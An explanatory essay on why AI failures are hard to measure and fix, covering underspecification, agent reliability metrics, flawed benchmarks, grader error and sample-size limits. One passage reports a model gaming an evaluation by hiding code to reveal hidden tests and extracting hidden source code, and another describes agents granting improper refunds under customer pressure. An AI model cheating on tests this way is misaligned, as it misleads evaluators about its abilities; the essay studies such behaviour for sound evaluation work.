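# Why failures of AI systems are hard to measure, diagnose and repair

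## How a learned system differs from ordinary software when it fails

A failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an outcome that breaks a stated requirement, such as when a scan reader misses a tumour or a chatbot quotes a discount that the shop does not offer. Engineers have decades of practice at counting the failures of ordinary software and removing their causes. Much of that practice depends on people having written the program, so that an engineer can read the instructions and compare them with what the program should do. Machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, produces programs that nobody wrote instruction by instruction. Engineers have to infer the reliability of these programs from tests, trace their failures by experiment, and check each repair for side effects.

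In an invented example, an online shop has a refund agent that handles 100,000 requests a month. An agent is a model that acts through tools over many steps, and a model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The model only turns text into text. Ordinary software around it, called the scaffold, gives it a prompt with the refund policy, stores the conversation, connects it to tools such as the order database and the payment system, and controls the order of the steps. For each request, the scaffold saves a trace, the record of the messages, tool calls and results in that run. Deployment is real use after release, when the requests come from customers instead of testers.

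In a mature machine learning system, 95% or more of the code may be conventional, according to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), Google engineers' account of maintenance problems. When the refund agent fails, the cause may therefore be an ordinary bug in the scaffold, though the harder cases start in the model's weights.

### How training sets the weights

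Training starts with roughly random weights and a large set of examples. A training program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that gap, and adjusts every weight slightly to narrow it.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, which it multiplies by its input, and *w* starts at 3. For an input of 2 the desired output is 10, but the model gives 6, so the squared gap is 16. Its slope with respect to *w* is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. Moving *w* against the slope with a step size of 0.1 gives a new weight of 3 + 1.6 = 4.6. The output becomes 9.2, and the squared gap falls to 0.64. A current language model has billions of weights, and its training repeats this kind of step over vast amounts of text, with the next fragment of text as the desired output. Further rounds of training then reward answers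 that people or other programs score highly.

No one writes the rule "refuse a refund after 30 days" into a learned model that handles a shop's refund requests. A clerk can check any single answer against the shop's refund policy, but can't open the model and read how it will treat future requests. The rule is missing because, as Sculley and colleagues point out, developers use machine learning exactly where they cannot express the behaviour they want in software logic without relying on outside data.

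### From fault to failure

Specialists in dependable computing describe a breakdown as a chain of faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service that users receive deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* explains that a fault produces an error when it is activated, the error produces a failure when it propagates, and the failure can cause a new fault in whatever depends on the system.

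Suppose the shop accepts returns up to and including day 30, but a programmer writes "fewer than 30 days" in a conventional refund program. This mistake is the fault, and it has no effect until a customer applies on day 30. The program then marks the order "not eligible" (the error) and sends a refusal (the failure). If a clerk corrects the order before the message goes out, there is an error but no failure. The repair changes one comparison, and anyone who reads the new line knows how the program will handle every order on day 30.

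When the refund agent refuses the same customer, the failure is easy to recognise, but the rest of the chain is harder to follow. The model's internal state is a long array of unlabelled numbers, so an engineer cannot simply look up the entry that went wrong. The fault may be spread over millions of weights, each of which also contributes to correct answers, and there may be no single weight that is wrong.

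The fault can also lie in the data. In 2011, Idaho began building a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, some of whom then reported sudden, drastic cuts. A court ordered the state to disclose its method. According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a survey of AI products that did not work, the disclosure showed that the developers had discarded two thirds of their historical records because of entry errors and nonsensical values, and had fitted the formula to the rest. An engineer could have checked every line of the resulting calculation without finding this problem.

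The objective can also be at fault. If the shop trains its agent on customer satisfaction, the weights that score best may well be ones that grant refunds the policy forbids, even though the training worked as the shop specified. The 2004 definitions by Avižienis and colleagues do cover this case, because they count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. Their definition of a fault also suits learned systems, because it allows for a cause that is only "hypothesized". Such a cause is a claim to test, for instance by running the case again with one thing changed, or by studying the model's internal computations (interpretability).

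Engineers often skip the diagnosis and add more training examples of whatever went wrong, which may remove the failure without anyone learning what caused it. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, criticised the cost of this habit in driverless cars, where each new sensor or set of road conditions calls for another round of data. That criticism still holds, although some of her wider claims about what AI cannot do are now dated.

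### Many models, one test score

A model can fail even when its data is clean, its objective is sensible and its code is correct. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alex D'Amour and colleagues traced many cases of poor performance after release to what they called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that fit the training data and pass the same tests equally well. Which of these models the developer gets depends on chance.

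*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, a plain-language account by D'Amour and Heller (2021), describes an experiment on retinal photographs. Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that diabetes can cause. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random initialisation. They performed about equally well on held-out photographs, which resembled the training set but were not used in training. On photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than the held-out results had suggested they would.

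A likely reason is that a training set often contains several cues that agree with one another. A model can label a lesion correctly from its shape or from a tint that happens to accompany it, and the difference shows only when a new camera changes the tint. The refund agent can have the same problem. If every legitimate request in the shop's test set is also politely and completely worded, a model that verifies the customer's identity will get the same score as one that responds to polite wording. Their decisions will differ when a thief politely requests a refund using a stolen order number.

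D'Amour and Heller describe the same pattern in fifty image classifiers that differed only in the random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). Their accuracy was nearly the same on ordinary pictures, but on some sets of blurred or pixelated pictures it varied orders of magnitude more. Models for skin conditions had similar overall accuracy, but their accuracy on particular skin types differed. Language models trained with different seeds relied to different degrees on associations between gender and occupation.

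The journal version, D'Amour et al. (2022), treats this as a distinct failure mode, separate from the familiar problem of testing on one kind of data and deploying on another. The spread in the ten retinal models' results supports that distinction. If the new camera merely made the task harder, we would expect all ten models to lose about the same amount of performance.

These results are dated and have limits. The medical models came from research pipelines validated only on randomly held-out data, whereas a regulated medical device has to pass further checks. The language models were from the generation of BERT, an early system that is small by current standards. The effect did persist in a larger vision model pretrained on 300 million images, even when the researchers varied the seed only in the last stage of training. That setup is closer to how developers work today, but the result doesn't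 show how much current agents vary from seed to seed, and hardly anyone could afford to train fifty copies of a leading model to find out.

### Why a small change does not stay small

Programmers keep ordinary software manageable by dividing it into parts with limited connections, so that a change to the tax calculation doesn't affect the address form. A trained model has no such divisions. If the values of one input change, the weight the model gives to all the others may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They say the same of adding or removing inputs, selecting training data, and changing nearly any setting of the training procedure.

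A small fraud model might have two inputs, the age of a customer's account and the number of past orders. Older accounts tend to have more orders, so training may divide the influence between the two inputs. If the shop removes account age and retrains the model, past orders will take over most of the influence, though nobody changed that input. Customers with old accounts and few orders will then get different decisions.

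Improvements can do harm in the same way. Sculley and colleagues describe an input that was badly calibrated when the model learned from it. To use invented numbers, the input might read 10% too high, and training would compensate with a correspondingly low weight. If another team then corrects the input without telling anyone, its contribution becomes about 9% too small, and the model's output gets worse even though the input is now more accurate.

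The Google engineers wrote before today's language models existed, but the refund agent has a very similar problem. Its model processes the whole prompt together, so a new paragraph about holiday returns can change how it treats damaged goods, even though the model's weights are the same. A regression is a case that the system handled correctly before a change and wrongly after it. In ordinary code, an engineer can often work out which cases a change could affect. With a learned system, it is safest to assume that a change could affect any case, so checking a repair takes much more work than making it.

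### What uncounted failures cost

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MIDAS, an automated system for detecting fraud in unemployment claims. One claimant had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. MIDAS classified the mismatch as fraud without human review, according to Northern Express. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

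*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives the most precise figures. Up to September 2015, MIDAS decided 40,195 fraud cases by algorithm alone, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. In another 22,589 cases a person had some part in the decision, and 44% were wrong. Together that makes roughly 44,000 false findings out of some 63,000. Other counts differ. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) gives an error rate of 93%, from an initial state review of more than 50,000 potential cases.

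The law at the time added a 400% penalty to the benefits that the state reclaimed. *Automated Stategraft* (Kohl, 2024) describes one of Kohl's clients, a disabled veteran who had received $8,946 and faced a further $43,846 in penalties. The agency sent many notices to old addresses, and a finding became final if the claimant did not appeal within 30 days. Brian Russell, whose case opens the survey by Raji and colleagues, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Others had their wages garnished or lost their homes to foreclosure, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 plaintiffs. The class was that small partly because a ruling had limited it to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after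 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022).

MIDAS is weak evidence about machine learning. Kohl blames faulty programming, and the claimants' lawsuit, as Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* reported it, describes a search for discrepancies in their files. Both accounts suggest written rules more than trained weights. The case should still worry anyone who runs a learned system, because the false findings in Michigan went on for nearly two years even though there were presumably rules to read.

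The agency had signs that the system was failing. Suspected fraud rose to five times its former level, and appeals repeatedly overturned the agency's accusations. Charette reports that the agency defended the system against internal warnings and, as of 2018, still refused to explain why MIDAS had gone so wrong.

### Measurable systems and credible claims

A system is measurable if someone can estimate its failure rate, which is the share of requests from a stated kind of use that end in failure. MIDAS was measurable from its first month. A caseworker who rechecked twenty of its purely automated decisions, chosen at random, could have expected to find about seventeen wrong.

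A claim about a system is credible if other people have good reason to believe it. The agency announced that MIDAS was a great success, but when lawyers challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them, according to Carr. Even if the shop measured its refund agent with great care, an outsider would have little reason to accept the result if the shop published only the final percentage. Avižienis and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of dependability, the ability to deliver service that can "justifiably be trusted".

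Before the shop can measure anything, it has to separate two kinds of failure by the refund agent. Ordinary failures are wrong answers, such as a misquoted deadline or a refusal that the policy does not support. The customer usually notices and complains, and the shop corrects the mistake. Severe failures are payments to the wrong person. The shop may never recover that money, and the customer who was owed it may not find out for weeks.

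Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system handles 100,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 end in a wrong answer and 10 in a more severe failure, a misdirected payment. A new prompt then cuts wrong answers to 900 but raises misdirected payments to 20. Total failures drop from 1,010 to 920, so a dashboard with a single failure rate shows an improvement of about 9%, even though severe failures have doubled.

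## Defining a failure and scoring it

A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure and which requests are included. Reliability engineers have long defined reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function, without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating envelope (the users, inputs and tools for which the claim holds) and evidence. If the developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the old evidence may no longer apply.

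No one could check a claim that the refund agent is "99% reliable". "In June, fewer than 1% of requests about orders under £200 ended in a decision that broke the refund policy" is much closer to a checkable claim, because someone else could recount from the same traces and compare the results.

### What counts as a failure

The simplest definition of a failure is a wrong outcome, such as paying the wrong customer or the wrong amount. This definition misses cases where an agent reaches the right outcome in a bad way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. An outcome check passes that call because the caller was the account holder, but skipping the identity check could also let someone who had guessed a reference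 change another person's booking.

An agent can also do what the user asked and, in addition, something the user did not ask for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 tasks built around this problem. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11am, but the obvious way of moving it sends unsolicited invitations to the external partners included in the event. In another, the user wants "Alice's Q3 Plan email" forwarded, but two messages from Alice have that subject. Forwarding either one without asking counts as an unauthorised action.

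Pan and colleagues want the definition of failure to cover policy violations, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as well as wrong outcomes. They would also count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and declines to answer or passes the case to a person. That seems right for refunds, provided the shop also tracks how often the system does this, since an agent that passed every request to a clerk would be useless but have no failures.

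Pan and colleagues' treatment of reasoning is harder to apply. They count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a reasoning failure, but they acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. The shop can more reliably check the trace for actions, such as looking up the order before paying.

### Consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University surveyed aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other fields where failures can kill people. They found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), whether it keeps working when conditions change (robustness), whether it can detect when it is likely to fail (predictability), and how bad its failures are (safety). They turned these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

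To measure outcome consistency, a tester runs each task several times and records *p*, the share of runs that succeed. The score for one task is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks many times, and both succeed in 80% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so its consistency is 1 on every task. The erratic agent solves each task 80% of the time, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on every task. The steady agent solves 80% of the tasks five times in a row, while the erratic agent has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of doing so on any given task. Some benchmarks report this rate of five successes in a row as pass^5.

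The shop could work out which two tasks the steady agent fails, perhaps gift cards and split payments, and send those requests to a clerk. It can't do that with the erratic agent, because any request might be the one in five that goes wrong. The erratic agent is also easier to defraud. If it correctly refuses a fraudulent request 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent, a thief who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting paid at least once.

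An agent that failed every task on every run would score a perfect 1 for consistency, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy. Using a small number of runs also inflates the score, because luck makes some tasks look steadier than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. (The expected excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*) divided by the number of runs.) A high score is also undesirable for some uses, such as brainstorming, where few people want a tool that produces the same ideas every time.

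Other metrics in this group measure how much an agent varies from run to run in the kinds of action it takes, their order, its cost and its running time.

### Robustness

Each robustness metric is the agent's accuracy after a change that shouldn't matter, divided by its accuracy under normal conditions and capped at 1. If an agent's accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently, its prompt robustness is 0.9.

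Rabanser and colleagues made three kinds of change. They had a model rewrite the instructions as real users might type them, with abbreviations, fragments and small typos. They changed data formats, so that a departure time read "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", and renamed fields in the tools. They also gave each tool call a 20% chance of hitting a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, that a retry could overcome.

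### Predictability

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nothing in the chatbot's reply signalled that it might be wrong. The predictability metrics test whether an agent's stated confidence would have helped in such a case.

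Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A tester groups the agent's answers by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on 100 requests and gets 80 right, then reports 60% confidence on another 100 and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, the average is 0.05, and the calibration score is 0.95.

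Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence ranks its successes above its failures. It is calculated as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Suppose an agent's confidence on five requests was 95, 90, 80, 70 and 60, and it failed the third and fifth. Its three successes and two failures make six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in every pair except 70 against 80, so discrimination is 5/6, or 0.83. Random confidence would score about 0.5.

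An agent can do well on one of these and badly on the other. If the steady agent reports 80% confidence on all ten tasks, it is perfectly calibrated, because it succeeds 80% of the time. But its confidence is useless for deciding which requests to send to a clerk. Ideally, this agent would report 100% on the eight tasks it completes and 0% on the two it fails.

The group's overall measure of predictability, the Brier score, reflects this difference. It is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The steady agent scores 0.84 if its confidence is always 80%, and would score 1 if its confidence were 100% on every task it passes and 0% on every task it fails.

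### Safety

Rabanser and colleagues use "safety" narrowly, for the damage an agent does while attempting legitimate work. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint on a list, such as a requirement to verify the customer's identity. Each task with a violation gets a severity weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity.

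The safety score depends heavily on the weights. A version of the refund agent that commits 16 minor violations and 4 severe ones in 1,000 tasks has a violation rate of 2%, an average severity of 0.4 and a safety score of 0.992. A version that commits 32 minor violations and no severe ones in 1,000 tasks gets the same score, because the weights count one severe violation as equal to four minor ones. A shop whose severe violations are payments to thieves may well consider one of them worse than four minor violations.

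The Princeton group keeps safety out of its overall reliability score for a related reason, which is that averaging hides rare disasters. The safety score also hides them to some extent, so it is better to publish the number of failures at each level of severity.

### What the study found

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Tau-bench is close to the refund agent's job. The agent serves a simulated airline customer, looks up and changes database records, and must follow a written policy. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is) to zero.

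Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on tau-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways of attempting the same task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Most handled tool faults and altered data formats well. Rewording the instructions made several models perform worse, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to an entirely different web search.

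The results on confidence are less clear. The main text reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models and that discrimination has generally improved on tau-bench. But the captions to the detailed tau-bench plots report severe overconfidence in all the agents and, for most models, no relation between confidence and correctness. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 were partial exceptions. On this evidence, the shop shouldn't use its agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds a clerk checks, unless it has tested that confidence on its own requests.

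Recent models broke fewer constraints than older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model.

These findings have several limits, most of which the researchers list. They used one scaffold per benchmark, and another scaffold might give quite different results. Setting the temperature to zero may overstate the consistency of agents that need a higher setting to perform well. A model, GPT-4o, judged the violations. The tau-bench results rest on only 26 tasks, so each task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

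The overall score also depends on debatable weights. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it, the same share as consistency in cost and running time. The results for individual metrics are therefore more useful than the trend in the overall score.

### Whether better models make these metrics redundant

Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. These differences would disappear if agents became capable enough to always succeed, because such an agent is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

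The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply allows. High accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be, so the metric becomes less informative well before an agent is perfect. At an average accuracy of 80%, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 95% it can't fall below 0.81, and at 99% it can't fall below 0.96.

The argument doesn't work for robustness or safety. An agent can score 99% on a benchmark's wording and do much worse when customers phrase their requests differently. The score also doesn't show how many of the remaining failures are severe.

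*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo on 13 tau-bench tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. The two models had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Both models are old and 13 tasks are few, but a company that chose between them on pass^5 alone would have missed this difference.

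### When the answer key is wrong

Every formula so far assumes that each run has been correctly marked as a success or a failure. In tau-bench, a program marks each run by comparing the final state of the database with the state the benchmark's designers expected. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron, Yu and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 (*SABER*, 2025).

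Kirgis and colleagues checked the same 50 tasks before they knew of that result, and judged 25 to be flawed. In nine, the answer key contradicted the written policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous. The other eight had database or grading errors, such as a date of birth in the key that didn't match the records. The two teams agreed on 20 flawed tasks, so a few verdicts depend on who checks.

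When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 flawed tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the flawed tasks. Some of that rise was inevitable because the team had begun its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing hard tasks raises the average. The correction is justified only because people then checked each task by hand and found a specific fault.

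A wrong answer key also distorts the reliability metrics, making some look worse and others better. An agent that follows the policy and is rightly confident looks overconfident when the program marks it wrong. A task that no agent can pass makes agents look more consistent, because they fail it every time. This fits Rabanser and colleagues' comparison of the full set of tasks with the clean one, in which predictability improved the most on the clean set and consistency did not reliably improve.

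Scoring errors can favour the agent too. In tau²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in which the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. On these tasks, a run in which the agent does nothing gets the same result from the check as a correct run.

Programming benchmarks have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs that many developers used to compare models. A model's repair must pass tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. This means at least 16% of the whole benchmark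 is seriously flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so any repair that gave the function another name failed, even if it worked. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

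These flaws should make scores too low, but OpenAI also found a reason for scores to be too high. All the leading models it examined could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks, which means they had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the release in which that parameter had appeared.

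OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, as before. Others were too loose and would pass an incomplete repair. The engineers chose this flaw as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

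The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be good repairs that happened to satisfy a bad test, but we can't tell how many from the score alone.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

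Even with a correct answer key, someone has to decide how to score a model that gets the answer by breaking the rules. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's time horizon on its set of software tasks. METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any public model it had tested with its usual scaffold.

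METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable measurements. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks were left with no data.

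The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. There are arguments against each rule. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with programming it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

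The shop faces the same choice if its agent satisfies customers by giving refunds that the policy forbids. It should decide how to score such cases before it sees the results, and report the number of them separately so that readers who prefer another rule can apply it.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

The shop can't afford to have people read 100,000 conversations a month, so it will probably use a model as the grader, which decides whether each reply is a failure. Graders make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the flawed tasks among the 50 in tau-bench, and compared its verdicts with their own. It caught 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Going by its raw count, 70% of the benchmark was flawed instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged 9.

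If the error rates are known, a short calculation removes their effect on the total. Suppose the refund agent's grader flags 3% of replies, catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good replies (all invented numbers). Call the true failure rate *r*. Flags come from real failures that the grader catches and from good replies that it flags by mistake, so:

0.03 = 0.80 × *r* + 0.02 × (1 − *r*)

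Solving for *r* gives (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. For a month of 100,000 requests, the numbers look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,026 | 256 | 1,282 |
| Good replies | 1,974 | 96,744 | 98,718 |
| Total | 3,000 | 97,000 | 100,000 |

The raw figure of 3% is more than twice the true rate. The grader correctly passes 98% of good replies, but there are so many more good replies than bad ones that about two thirds of its flags are false. The share of false flags grows as an agent improves. Real violations are rare among the newest models in the Princeton study, so the violation rates that GPT-4o produced for them warrant caution.

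The corrected failure rate of 1.3% depends heavily on the share of good replies that the grader wrongly flags. If that share is 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate falls to 0.6%, and if it is 1.5%, the rate rises to 1.9%. The share of real failures that the grader catches matters much less: lowering it from 80% to 70% raises the corrected rate only to 1.5%. The shop should therefore put most of its checking effort into replies that are actually good.

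To find the two error rates, people have to judge a set of cases. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) did this for an automatic grader with 200 cases, one that should pass and one that should fail from each of 100 tasks. Two annotators judged the cases blind and agreed on 96% of them. Once the disagreements were settled, the results showed that the grader had accepted two bad cases and rejected two good ones, an error rate of 2% in each direction.

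Using equal numbers of good and bad cases is sensible, because a random sample of 200 refund replies would contain only two or three real failures. But failures made for a test may be easier to spot than the ones customers meet, which would make the grader's measured catch rate too high. The grader's error rates can also change when the agent changes. If a new prompt makes the replies longer, the grader may flag more of the good ones, and the shop would measure a higher failure rate even though the agent fails no more often.

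This correction doesn't work for counting very rare events. If 10 payments a month go to the wrong person, a grader that wrongly flags 2% of good replies will also raise about 2,000 false alarms, and a tiny error in the estimate of that 2% would change the corrected count by more than 10. To count misdirected payments, the shop would do better to use an ordinary program, which can check for every request whether the account that received the refund is the one that paid for the order.

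## How much testing a reliability claim needs

If the shop sends 3,000 test requests to its refund agent and finds no misdirected payments, the measured failure rate is zero. But the shop handles 100,000 requests a month, so a failure too rare to appear in the tests could still happen many times a month.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the true rate of misdirected payments, and assume that each test is an independent random draw from the requests that customers really send. One test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

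(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Three thousand clean tests therefore leave a bound of 0.1%, or 100 misdirected payments a month. To lower the bound to one a month, the shop needs 300,000 clean tests, as many as the requests it receives in three months. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the constant from 3 to 4.6, which is why Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, asks for about 4,600 failure-free trials to support a failure probability of one in 1,000, and 46,000 for one in 10,000.

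The bound is the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, and the true rate may be much lower. A run of 3,000 tests would find no failures 74% of the time with the old prompt, which misdirects 10 payments a month, and 55% of the time with the new prompt, which misdirects 20. So the shop could easily test both versions, find no failures in either, and release the worse one.

Most public safety benchmarks are smaller than this, and far too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to eight of them. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests, so a model that refuses them all could still comply with as many as one in 174. The largest of the eight has 2,100 items, which lowers the bound to one in 701. A model whose true rate of harmful answers was one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench. Seven of the eight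 benchmarks are adequate for common failures, since they have at least the 299 prompts needed to make the chance of missing a rate of one in 100 less than 5%.

Some developers publish a failure rate of 0% without stating the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that some trials may still have failed, because the developer may have rounded the rate to 0%.

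### One failure, and tests that resemble each other

If the test turns up one failure, the shop has to find the value of *p* at which seeing either no failures or one would be 5% likely. That raises the constant from 3 to 4.74, and each further failure raises it again:

| Failures in the test | Bound from 3,000 tests, per month | Tests needed for a bound of one a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300,000 |
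| 1 | 158 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 210 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 258 | 775,000 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) gives the equivalent figures for a much weaker claim, that a simulated robot fails less than 5% of the time. Showing this with 90% confidence takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 306 if ten fail.

A test with one failure can still be evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates. Kaur compares how well a result fits two rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 trials favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate should have produced about five failures. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1. No failures in 520 trials would favour the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, so either result would be weak evidence.

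All these numbers assume that the tests are independent. Suppose the shop writes 120 requests and has a model reword each one until it has 25 versions. That makes 3,000 tests, but an agent that handles one version correctly will usually handle the other 24 correctly too. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With *m* = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 3,000 tests count as about 880 independent tests, and the bound rises from 100 misdirected payments a month to about 340. If all 25 versions of a request always gave the same result, the tests would count as only 120 and the bound would be 2,500. Kaur describes the correction as an approximation and recommends also fitting a statistical model of the dependence.

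A published count can be hard to interpret, as in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would lead to such a response. But the card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one.

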